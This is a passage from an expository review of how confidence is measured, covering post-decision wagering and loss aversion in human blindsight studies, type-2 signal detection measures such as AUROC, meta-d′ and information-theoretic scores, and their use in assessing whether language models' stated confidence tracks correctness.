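Colin Clifford and colleagues offered a related explanation of GY's results, showing that a signal detection model could reproduce his behaviour even if he used the same sensory evidence for his answers and his bets. Persaud replied that the method does not assume the evidence is different. If GY used the same evidence, Persaud argued, he used it successfully for his answers but not for his bets, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. Loss aversion could explain the difference, since evidence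 strong enough to favour one answer may not be strong enough to make a large bet seem worthwhile.

### Changing the stakes

If bets measured awareness directly, the amount of money at stake should not affect the result. Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested this with 13 people in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. Participants briefly saw either a four-letter word or a pronounceable non-word, followed by a pattern that made it harder to read. They decided which they had seen and then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials.

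Fleming and Dolan measured how long each participant needed to see the letters to be right 79% of the time. They then showed letters for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time, mixing the durations within each block. To make large bets affordable, they paid out on one randomly chosen trial from each block. Participants knew this, so they had reason to treat every bet as if it counted.

In Fleming and Dolan's model, a person uses the same evidence for her answer and her bet. Stronger evidence lies further from the boundary between answering "word" and "non-word", and makes her answer more likely to be right. She bets high when her answer is likely enough to be right, given the possible gains and losses.

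The model treats a gain of V pounds as worth Vʳ and a loss of V pounds as costing sVᵗ. Here s measures loss aversion, and r and t determine how quickly extra money matters less. If the high bet is H and the low bet L, the model predicts a high bet when

p/(1 − p) > s(Hᵗ − Lᵗ)/(Hʳ − Lʳ)

If r and t were both 1, this would reduce to the simpler rule above, with s in place of k, and the stakes would make no difference. Fleming and Dolan assumed that r was smaller than t and that both were below 1, so increasing the stakes adds less to the value of a win than to the pain of a loss. For example, with s at 2, r at 0.7 and t at 0.9, someone choosing between 50p and £1 would need to be about 71% sure before betting high, and someone choosing between 50p and £10 would need to be about 77% sure.

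The participants behaved much as the model predicted. As the high bet increased, they chose it less often after correct answers, even when the letters were easiest to see. Their ability to tell words from non-words did not change. The larger bet mainly affected their criterion for betting high. Adding a loss aversion parameter to the model made it fit the bets much better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

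Participants' estimated loss aversion ranged from 1.94 to 4.53, averaging 2.74. In the simpler formula, which ignores the size of the bet, these values give confidence thresholds for betting high that range from 66% to 82%, with 73% at the average. Two people who were both 75% sure could therefore bet differently. If GY had average loss aversion and knew only that he was right 70% of the time, he would have had reason to bet low on every trial. Fleming and Dolan argue that an experimenter could make GY appear more or less aware by changing the size of the bet.

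One possible solution is to measure how well people's bets separate right answers from wrong ones, ignoring how often they bet high. Fleming and Dolan did this with a type-2 version of d′, which compares the rates of high bets after right and wrong answers. Their model predicted that larger stakes would leave this measure almost unchanged or raise it slightly. But for the letters hardest to see, the measure fell from 0.91 when the high bet was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. Across all three durations, the rate of betting errors, meaning high bets on wrong answers and low bets on right ones, rose from 34% to 45%.

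Loss aversion in the model does not explain this fall. The prospect of winning or losing a large sum may have interfered with people's ability to monitor their own performance, but Fleming and Dolan note that this would probably have made people's answers worse too, and the answers did not get worse. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 13 participants and one task. Still, the result suggests that stakes can affect how well people's bets separate their right answers from their wrong ones, as well as how cautiously they bet.

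The same issue arises when people can decline to answer. Fleming and Dolan cite a 2007 study in which Philip Higham gave people an aptitude test and let them leave questions blank. When wrong answers carried a larger penalty, people became more cautious about answering and their scores fell. Someone who only counted the blanks could have mistaken this caution for ignorance.

Previous wins and losses can also influence bets. Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), in *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, had students predict red or black on a simulated roulette wheel. Some rated their confidence in each prediction, while others bet between 10p and 90p. With each extra loss in a row, the odds that a student would bet more than usual rose by about a third. Confidence ratings did not rise as losing streaks grew, whether students were paid for correct predictions or lost money for wrong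 ones. Studer and colleagues concluded that the students who bet were trying to recover their losses. A high bet can therefore reflect a wish to win money back as well as confidence.

Comparing one person's bets under two conditions avoids some of these problems. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues showed GY weaker patterns on his sighted side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He was just as willing to bet high on his blind side, but his bets there were less closely related to whether he was right. A general reluctance to risk money cannot easily explain this difference, because it would apply to both sides.

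### Judging an answer and having an experience

In that experiment, GY also reported awareness on 43% of trials on his sighted side but only 3% on his blind side. His willingness to bet was therefore a poor guide to whether he reported seeing anything. He could have learned that his blind-side answers were often right without any visual experience of the patterns.

Anil Seth had made this distinction in 2008 in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*: he accepted that a bet can measure what someone thinks about her decision, but not that it directly measures what she experiences. Because experience is subjective, he argued, "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job". Researchers also need an explicit theory connecting the behaviour to the experience.

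Persaud, McLeod and Cowey answered in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments show what wagering measures. Seth replied in *Theories and measures of consciousness develop together*. The two positions are partly compatible, since experiments can show that bets change with the stakes or with attitudes to risk, but researchers need a theory to decide whether those changes count against bets as a measure of awareness. Dienes and Seth later argued that researchers must validate any measure by showing that it behaves as theory predicts.

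Jimenez and colleagues report that the philosopher David Rosenthal reached a conclusion similar to Seth's. Rosenthal held that even a bet free of the other problems would measure consciousness only indirectly, much as an ordinary confidence rating does. Sandberg compared ways to measure awareness and found that bets were less closely related to performance than clarity or confidence ratings were.

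Seth's objection matters less for a language model's stated confidence, which is a judgement about an answer. A bet on that answer concerns the same judgement, so it could be a useful check on the stated confidence even if it reveals nothing about experience.

### Bets that do not depend on attitudes to risk

Schurger and Sher suggested letting people choose whether their own answer or a random event, such as a coin flip, would decide the outcome. Dienes and Seth used a version of this, called *no-loss gambling*, in their experiment with sweets and shuffled cards. Students either won a sweet or got nothing, whichever option they chose.

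If a sweet is worth u to a student, relying on her answer is worth pu and relying on the card is worth 0.5u. She should rely on her answer whenever p is above 0.5, and u makes no difference as long as she wants the sweet. Loss aversion does not matter because she cannot lose anything. Her attitude to risk does not matter either, because the options differ only in the chance of winning.

The students' choices fitted this reasoning. They were right 75% of the time when they relied on their answers, 17 percentage points more than when they chose the card. The difference was about 10 points for students who bet sweets and 15 for those who gave verbal ratings. The difference had almost no correlation with risk aversion (0.04). No-loss gambling was therefore about as sensitive as asking people directly, and it avoided uncertainty over what they meant by "guess".

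A single choice between an answer and a coin flip shows only whether a person's confidence is above or below 50%. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud tested a more precise version, called *matching probabilities*, in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (2014). A person has a ticket that wins a prize if her answer is right. She states the lowest chance of winning at which she would swap it for a lottery ticket with the same prize. A computer then draws a number at random. She keeps her ticket if the number is below the one she stated, and gets a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning if it is above.

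Suppose she is 70% sure. If she says 50% and the computer draws 60%, she has to exchange her 70% chance for a 60% one. If she says 90% and the computer draws 80%, she keeps her 70% chance and misses an 80% one. Saying 70% avoids both mistakes. As in no-loss gambling, she either wins the prize or gets nothing, so saying 70% is best for her as long as she wants the better chance of winning.

Massoni and colleagues compared this method with plain ratings and with a form of betting called the *quadratic scoring rule*. Each of 113 students used one of the three methods while judging which of two circles contained more dots. Under the quadratic rule, students chose from a list of payments without seeing any probabilities. A choice corresponding to a confidence of p paid 10 − 10(1 − p)² euro cents for a right answer and 10 − 10p² for a wrong one.

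A student who is 80% sure earns the most on average by choosing the payments for 80%, which are 9.6 cents if she is right and 3.6 if she is wrong. Her average is then 8.4 cents. The payments for 50% guarantee her 7.5 cents, and those for 100% give her an average of 8. A student who dislikes risk might accept a lower average for a smaller gap between the payments, and so appear less confident than she is.

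To judge the methods, Massoni and colleagues estimated how well each student could perceive the difference in dots. They then used signal detection theory to calculate how confident an ideal observer with the same information would be, and how well that confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Replies of 50% | Replies of 100% | Correlation between students' actual and predicted discrimination |
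|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain rating | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.29 |
| Quadratic scoring rule | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.06 |
| Matching probabilities | 3.8% | 22.6% | 0.36 |

The confidence levels from matching probabilities were closest to the predictions. The quadratic rule did worst on most comparisons. Risk aversion could explain why so many students chose the payments for 50%, but not why nearly 40% of choices were at the other extreme, where the theory predicted about 18%. Students may have struggled to translate their confidence into pairs of payments.

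The advantage of matching probabilities over plain ratings is less certain, because the difference between their correlations could easily be due to chance. The scale for plain ratings also started at 75%, and an unusually large share of replies stayed there. None of the methods eliminated overconfidence. Across all three, when students gave 100%, they were right only 86.9% of the time.

The comparison also assumes that people base their confidence on the same evidence as their answers. If confidence partly depends on a separate evaluation, the method that best fits the theory might not measure confidence best.

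### What a wager can establish

Bets are most useful when verbal reports are unavailable or hard to interpret. Dienes and Seth describe experiments in which rhesus monkeys bet tokens on their judgements and tended to bet more when they were right. Even when they bet the least, the monkeys were right more often than chance. By the criteria used for people, their bets suggested both conscious and unconscious knowledge.

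Ted Ruffman and colleagues used a similar method with three-year-olds, who might not understand a question about confidence. The children bet counters on their predictions of where a character in a story would go. They often bet heavily on the wrong place even though they looked towards the right one, so their bets matched their stated answers rather than the knowledge that seemed to guide their eyes.

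An ordinary bet can show whether a person's confidence is above her threshold for risking the money, but the experimenter usually does not know that threshold, whereas a no-loss choice sets it at a known value. Researchers can also measure how well bets separate right answers from wrong ones if they have many bets and a record of which answers were right. If someone bets more on her right answers, she has information about her accuracy that can guide a choice. But as Dienes and Seth point out, simple machine learning programs can learn to bet well, so betting well does not require consciousness.

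Giving a language model a choice between two ways to win a prize, with nothing to lose, could help to test whether its stated confidence guides its behaviour, provided the model understands the choice and is trying to win. Suppose the model that answered "1986" with 90% stated confidence could choose between winning the prize if its answer was right and entering a lottery with a 70% chance of winning the same prize. If it chose the lottery, loss aversion could not explain the mismatch with its stated confidence, because it could not lose anything either way. The choice would fit any confidence below 70%, including the 0.55 probability the model gave to the text "1986".

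## The case for measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong

A no-loss bet sets a person's criterion at a known value, but signal detection theory also lets researchers use ordinary ratings when the criterion is unknown, by comparing how often the person is sure when right with how often they are sure when wrong. On this view, the best confidence signal, whether a phrase, a bet or a token probability, is the one that most clearly separates right answers from wrong ones.

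### Sure when right and sure when wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It labels 56 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones as "sure".

| | Sure | Unsure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The *type-2 hit rate* is the share of right answers that the model was sure of, which is 56 out of 70, or 0.80. The *type-2 false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong answers that it was sure of, which is 12 out of 30, or 0.40. The hit rate is higher, so the model's confidence carries some information about whether it is right.

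Simpler summaries, such as how often a model is right about whether it knows an answer, can mislead. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to several models and asked them separately whether they knew the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of three commercial models, saying "yes" when it was right or "no" when it was wrong on 90.7% of questions. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so its agreement would have been higher if it had always said "yes". The published figures imply that it said "yes" to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 84% and 53%, a much wider gap, although its overall agreement was only 81.9%.

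Correlations between confidence and accuracy have a similar weakness. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone too modest to rate any answer highly. Her ratings would not correlate with her accuracy, even if she could privately tell which answers were weak.

More detailed ratings show what happens when the criterion moves. Suppose the model in the example had chosen from four levels of confidence:

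| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certain | 35 | 3 |
| Fairly sure | 21 | 9 |
| Doubtful | 10 | 9 |
| Guessing | 4 | 9 |

If only "certain" counts as high confidence, the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. Including "fairly sure" gives rates of 0.80 and 0.40, as in the first table, and including "doubtful" as well gives 0.94 and 0.70. Both rates rise as the criterion loosens, even though the ratings stay the same.

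Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the *type-2 ROC curve*. The area under it is the AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. With only "sure" and "unsure", the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area is

(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2 = (1 + 0.80 − 0.40)/2 = 0.70

With all four levels the area is 0.77. The coarser ratings lose some information because they treat "certain" and "fairly sure" as ties.

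### Why the ordinary d′ formula fails here

Some researchers instead apply the formula for d′ to the type-2 rates, which in the example gives z(0.80) − z(0.40), or about 1.1. Park and colleagues used this *type-2 d′* as their main measure, and Fleming and Dolan used it for bets. The formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread.

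Susan Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that confidence in right and wrong answers cannot follow normal curves if the evidence for the original question does. On a two-way question, a person answers correctly when the evidence falls on the correct side of her boundary. The boundary therefore cuts each curve into a larger piece, which produces the right answers, and a tail, which produces the wrong ones. Neither piece is a normal curve. As a result, type-2 d′ changes when a person becomes more or less willing to call herself sure, even if her evidence and her use of it stay the same.

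Moving the criterion for confidence can change type-2 d′ enough to matter. Consider someone with a d′ of 1.75 on two-way questions who makes the best possible use of her evidence when she rates her answers. If she is sure of 88% of her wrong answers, she will be sure of 97% of her right ones, and her type-2 d′ will be about 0.70. If she raises her criterion for being sure until those figures fall to 53% and 84%, her type-2 d′ will rise to about 0.94.

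Those rates are almost the same as the ones for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Park and colleagues reported a type-2 d′ of 0.68 for Gemini and 0.95 for Claude, and took the low figure as evidence that Gemini was poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The trivia questions were open-ended, so the comparison with two-way questions is only an illustration, but it suggests that the two models may differ mainly in how readily they say "yes".

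AUROC does not have this fault because it requires no assumption about how the evidence is distributed and covers every criterion that the ratings allow.

### How the task limits confidence

A different problem with AUROC is that it depends on how hard the questions are. Fleming and Lau describe someone who is guessing between two options. Half her answers are right by luck, and nothing in her evidence distinguishes them from the wrong ones. Her AUROC will be 0.5 no matter how well she judges her own uncertainty.

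The limit on AUROC is higher for easier tasks. If the woman listening for the doorbell has a d′ of 2, and rings and silences are equally common, she is right 84% of the time. Her AUROC will be about 0.80 if her confidence makes full use of the same evidence as her answers. If the water gets louder and her d′ falls to 1.05, she is right 70% of the time and the best AUROC she can reach is about 0.67. Only the noise has changed, but a researcher who compared the two AUROCs might conclude that she had become worse at judging when she had heard correctly.

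In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction called *meta-d′*. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind her answers, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings.

To estimate it, a researcher first calculates d′ from the answers, then works out how often each confidence rating occurs among the right answers and among the wrong ones. *HMeta-d*, Fleming's 2017 paper on fitting the model, explains that these two distributions overlap only slightly when someone monitors their own performance well. A computer searches for the sensitivity and confidence criteria most likely to produce the distributions, while keeping the observer's preference for one answer over the other at its actual level.

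Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, the researcher can divide one by the other:

efficiency = meta-d′/d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost between the answer and the rating.

The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose the 100 questions in the example were two-way questions and the model had no preference for either answer. Its 70% accuracy would give a d′ of 1.05. An ideal observer with that d′ who was sure of 40% of her wrong answers would be sure of only 64% of her right ones. To be sure of 80%, she would need a d′ of about 1.9, so the ratio is about 1.8. A ratio above 1 may mean that the model's confidence used information that its answer did not, as when someone notices a mistake just after making it, or that the assumptions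 behind the calculation are wrong.

Those assumptions are fairly demanding. The task must require a choice between two alternatives, such as "ring" and "no ring", because d′ measures how well someone tells them apart. The evidence for each alternative must follow a normal curve, and in the standard version both curves must have the same spread. The questions should also be about equally hard. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones just by following difficulty, which raises the ratio.

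A low ratio can also have more than one cause. Fleming and Lau point out that a person's evidence may fade before she rates her answer, or her criterion for "sure" may drift from one question to the next, and that meta-d′ cannot distinguish between the two.

### How well the correction works

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large sets of human data, all from two-choice perception tasks. To check that each measure responded to the quality of confidence, Rahnev lowered the confidence ratings of a few right answers by one point and raised those of a few wrong answers. All 17 measures fell, and changing the ratings on 2% of the answers reduced average meta-d′ in one data set from 1.14 to 0.98.

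Rahnev's main test was whether the measures also changed with task difficulty, when they should not. AUROC was 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest, and meta-d′ was 2.47 higher, so both depend heavily on performance. The ratio meta-d′/d′ was 0.18 lower, so dividing by d′ removes most of the dependence but slightly overcorrects.

Rahnev also recoded the ratings to imitate people who are less or more confident overall. Higher confidence raised the ratio by 0.27 standard deviations and AUROC by 0.51. In theory, neither should have changed. *Measuring metacognitive performance*, a 2021 paper by Guggenmos, had already found that the ratio was related to task performance.

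Low reliability is a much bigger problem than these effects. When the same people took a test on different days, giving 400 answers each day, their ratios on different days had a correlation of only 0.42. The ratio also becomes unstable when d′, its denominator, is below about 1, which corresponds to roughly 69% correct on a two-way task. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person, and 400 for comparing individuals.

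Rahnev still keeps the ratio as the default, because none of the other 16 measures was clearly better, and advises using several measures together. Rahnev also warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 shows that information was lost between the answer and the rating, or that a ratio above 1 shows that information was gained.

Small samples need not be a problem for language models, because a researcher can put 10,000 questions to a model more easily than to a student. But many tests of models use open-ended questions that vary greatly in difficulty, and collecting more data will not make these tests fit the assumptions.

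### Measuring information instead

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that does not depend on normal curves. It is the amount by which knowing someone's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether she is right:

I(correct; confidence) = H(correct) − H(correct | confidence)

H is entropy in bits. It is 1 when right and wrong answers are equally likely and 0 when the result is certain. H(correct | confidence) is the average entropy that remains once the confidence rating is known.

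In the example, 70% of answers are right, so H(correct) is 0.881 bits. Among the 68 sure answers, 82% are right and the entropy is 0.672. Among the 32 unsure ones, 44% are right and it is 0.989. The weighted average is 0.774, so confidence provides about 0.108 bits. Dividing by the original uncertainty gives

I(correct; confidence)/H(correct) = 0.108/0.881 ≈ 0.12

The model's confidence therefore removes about 12% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The four-level ratings remove 18%. Dayan counts this sensitivity to detail as an advantage over the meta-d′ ratio, which gives no explicit credit to a person who can make finer distinctions.

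Dayan applied the measure to people judging which way a striped patch was tilted. One participant was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials. For this person, confidence provided 0.094 bits of information about whether an answer was right, or about 16% of the uncertainty. Although the high-confidence answers were almost always right, this share is modest because most of the low-confidence answers were right too.

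The measure ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. If the model in the example swapped "sure" and "unsure", the result would still be 0.12, while the AUROC would fall from 0.70 to 0.30. Small samples also tend to inflate the measure. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the confidence ratings at random, measuring the apparent information that remains and subtracting it from the original result.

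Dividing by H(correct) doesn't remove the effect of difficulty either. The ideal observer who is sure of 40% of her wrong answers scores about 0.04 on a two-way task where she is right 70% of the time, and about 0.12 on one where she is right 84% of the time. Dayan offers another version that divides by the information an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide, but this again requires a d′.

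Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, argues that Dayan's measure does not readily apply to tasks with more than two alternatives, and offers a more general version that also accounts for the stimulus and the person's response. Dayan's simpler formula can still be used for open-ended answers, since it requires only a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong for each. It then measures how informative the confidence is, but not how well the model used the evidence available to it.

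### Models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks that suit meta-d′. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They gave their answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

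| Task | Model | d′ | meta-d′/d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

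All the ratios are below 1, but most are fairly high. DeepSeek's ratio is about the same for positive and negative sentences as for deleted words, but the AUROC of its confidence is much higher on the first task, 0.80 compared with 0.57. That gap may simply reflect how much harder the second task was for the model. Across the nine cases, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

AUROC and the ratio can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower ratio. When models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. The exception was positive and negative sentences, where GPT-5 had a higher AUROC than Mistral but a lower ratio. The difference in AUROC was negligible, though, and the difference in the ratio could be due to chance.

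The low AUROCs are only partly due to difficulty. Outside the first task, the models used only part of the scale, and Mistral used just two levels for almost all its ratings. Its meta-d′ for deleted words was 0.86, and an ideal observer with that sensitivity and finely graded ratings would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Mistral's was 0.55, probably in large part because so many of its right and wrong answers had the same rating.

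In a separate experiment, warning the models that one kind of error was risky usually shifted their criterion for answering, which describes their behaviour rather than their stated confidence.

These results are good evidence that stated confidence can follow correctness closely on simple classification tasks, but they do not show what the ratings are based on. The sentences also varied in difficulty, which may have raised the ratios.

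### When the rating scale changes the result

If models use only a few of the available numbers, the choice of scale could affect how informative their confidence is. Dai and Wang calculated meta-d′ ratios for the same questions with different scales. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. A scale of 0–5 did worse than 0–20 for every model.

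The models did worse on less familiar scales. When the lowest permitted number was 60, GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69 and Qwen3 30B's to 0.43. On a scale of 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3 30B's ratings were well outside the limits. Dai and Wang also examined the probabilities that two of the models assigned to possible ratings on the 0–100 scale. Multiples of five received more than 92% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. Familiarity with round numbers therefore seems to affect which number a model writes, whatever its uncertainty.

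However, Dai and Wang's ratios measure something different from those of Servajean and Servajean. Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how often confidence was high on right and wrong answers, using different cut-offs. Neither figure measures how well the model chose between two alternatives, so the ratio largely compares two measures of the same confidence.

Their formula for meta-d′ is also essentially the type-2 d′ that Galvin's work undermines. They counted confidence as high if it was above a cut-off 90% or 95% of the way up the scale. Changing the scale can move the numbers a model uses most across that cut-off, which has the same effect as moving the criterion. The 0–20 scale may well be better, but AUROCs for each scale would be stronger evidence because they do not depend on one cut-off. The clustering on round numbers and the ratings outside the limits do not depend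 on the formula.

### Open-ended questions and a faulty marker

Some researchers have used meta-d′ on questions that do not offer two alternatives, such as "What year did Portugal join?", by treating "right" and "wrong" as if they were the alternatives. Cacioli did this with Llama 3 8B in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (April 2026), using token-probability confidence. Cacioli aimed to find the subject in which the model's confidence was least efficient and then train the model on that subject.

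The training brought no reliable improvement, and Cacioli traced the failure to the diagnosis. The model had run in a compressed format for the diagnosis but in a 16-bit format for the evaluation. On the same 3,000 questions, changing the format raised the ratio for arts and literature from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest. The subjects' rankings by ratio in the two formats were uncorrelated, but their rankings by AUROC were identical. Every value of d′ was below 1, in the range where Rahnev found the ratio unstable, so the ratio was a poor guide to where the model needed training.

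In July, Cacioli rejected this use of meta-d′ altogether in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). A model answering an open question always gives some answer, so there is no equivalent of the no-signal trials in a detection task. If "right" and "wrong" are used as the two alternatives instead, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ then stays near 1 by construction, and departs from 1 mainly because the spread of confidence differs between right and wrong answers.

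Cacioli used the information measure instead. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 from the Natural Questions set at seven temperatures. The confidence score was the average log probability of the tokens in each answer, so the results don't cover the confidence the models would have stated.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was on the trivia questions, the less informative its confidence was. The July revision withdrew this claim because the program that marked the answers was biased. It compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often rejected correct answers that appeared inside a longer sentence. Cacioli checked the program against 1,200 human judgements and found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. A new rule accepted any answer that contained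 a listed one.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 43% | 48% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 56% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54% | 58% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 63% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The information columns give I(correct; confidence)/H(correct) for the trivia questions at temperature 1. Before the correction, Mistral, which wrote the longest answers, appeared to have the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence. After the correction, it had the second-lowest accuracy and the third most informative confidence. This is probably because an answer's length affects both its average token probability and the chance that the marker wrongly rejects it, so the marker's mistakes could look like errors that the model's confidence had predicted.

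The rank correlation between accuracy and information went from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, −0.80 means little, because a third of all possible orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction. The corrected marks are also imperfect, since people in a further check judged that 18% of the answers still marked wrong were right.

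Other findings held up. On the trivia questions, Gemma 2's confidence was the least informative, half as informative as Llama 3 Base's. Every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature made the models less accurate, but for three of the four it barely changed how informative their confidence was. AUROC, the more familiar measure, ranked the models in the same order as the information measure on both sets of questions, so it would have worked as well for ranking them.

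### Information about correctness and reports of a state

When the marking changed, Mistral's information score fell by more than a third, although its answers and token probabilities stayed exactly the same. Correcting an answer key cannot make a report of an internal state less faithful. AUROC, meta-d′ and the information measure all compare confidence with correctness, so none of them measures faithfulness.

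A signal can separate right answers from wrong ones without reporting anything about the model. For example, the share of students who answered each trivia question correctly would probably predict most models' errors with an AUROC well above 0.5, because many questions that are hard for students are also hard for models. A model's stated confidence could also predict its errors if the model bases it on cues such as question difficulty, which Park and colleagues distinguish from the model's access to its own knowledge. Servajean and Servajean take no position on whether the models they tested monitor themselves, because they think what matters in practice is whether the ratings predict errors.

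The measures also leave out the overall level of confidence, which may be part of what a report conveys. Fleming and Lau raise this point about human awareness, citing an experiment in which Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham arranged two conditions so that people performed equally well in both but said they had seen the target more often in one. In a standard analysis this is a difference in criterion, which type-2 measures are designed to remove, but here it was the evidence that awareness had changed. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer to use the level of confidence as the indicator of awareness, and type-2 sensitivity to check that people are not giving ratings at random.

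The level of confidence matters for a language model's report too, and AUROC does not measure it. A model that always stated half its answer consistency, such as 30% when six out of ten repeated answers agreed, would have the same AUROC as a model that stated its exact consistency.

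## Whether there is one internal uncertainty to report

On the sceptical view, "internal uncertainty" is a loose name for several quantities, and a model's stated confidence could match one but not another. Similarly, a ranking of cities by size could be right for population but wrong for area.

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions and point out that it has no ground truth. We can look up when Portugal joined the European Economic Community, but not how uncertain the model was about the date. They also explain why measurements from different points in the computation can disagree. A model's activations determine its token probabilities, which determine how likely each meaning is, but information can be lost at each step. Two different sets of activations can therefore produce the same spread of meanings.

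In its strongest form, this view implies that there is no definite internal uncertainty for a report to match. A milder conclusion is that anyone who calls a report unfaithful has to say which quantity it fails to match.

### When token probability and consistency coincide

Token probability and answer consistency amount to the same thing, apart from chance, when a model answers immediately at temperature 1 and has only one way to write each answer. If the token probability is 0.55, the standard error of the share observed in k repeated answers is

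√(0.55 × 0.45/k)

If a model gives a particular answer half the time, the standard error of that answer's sampled frequency is 0.16 for ten samples and 0.11 for twenty. A researcher who draws this few will often find a gap of ten percentage points or more between two measures of the same quantity.

The probability of a response's exact wording and the consistency of its answer across samples differ when one answer has many wordings. If a model divides a 90% chance equally among ten phrasings of the same answer, each phrasing has a probability of 0.09, but the answer's consistency is 0.9.

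They also separate when a model reasons before it answers. The answer's token probability then depends on the reasoning the model has just written, while its consistency depends on all the reasoning it might have written. The overall probability of an answer a is

P(a) = Σ P(r) P(a | r)

where r is a possible line of reasoning. Suppose 60% of the model's attempts lead it to 1986 and 40% to 1985, and that it then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever year it has argued for. On any single attempt its token probability is 0.99, but only about 60% of its attempts end in 1986.

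Both numbers are correct. The 0.99 is the token probability of the answer given this particular reasoning, and the 60% is how often the model's reasoning leads to that answer. If the model says "I'm 99% sure", it faithfully reports its token probability but not how consistently it reaches the answer.

### Repeatability as the standard

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a single standard. A response is faithful if the certainty it expresses matches the probability that the model won't contradict it when asked again. Their faithfulness score, described earlier, is one minus the gap between the two.

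The researchers drew 20 more answers to each question and had Google's Gemini Ultra judge which ones contradicted the original. Under this rule, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" agree, whereas a test that required each answer to imply the other would count them as different. Gemini Ultra also rated each answer's *decisiveness*, which is how likely a reader would think it was to be true, judging only by the response. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on Gemini Ultra's contradiction judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own.

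One argument for this standard is that a model that can't distinguish its true answers from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally. Yona and colleagues also imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy videos and is very confident in it. If the model hedged to match its chance of being right, it would misrepresent its internal confidence.

Yona and colleagues restated the proposal in 2026. They argued that it gives "I am confident" a meaning users can act on, which is that the model would probably give the same answer again. They also considered it achievable, because a model only has to detect that its internal confidence is, say, 0.6 and match its wording to that number, whether or not 0.6 is justified.

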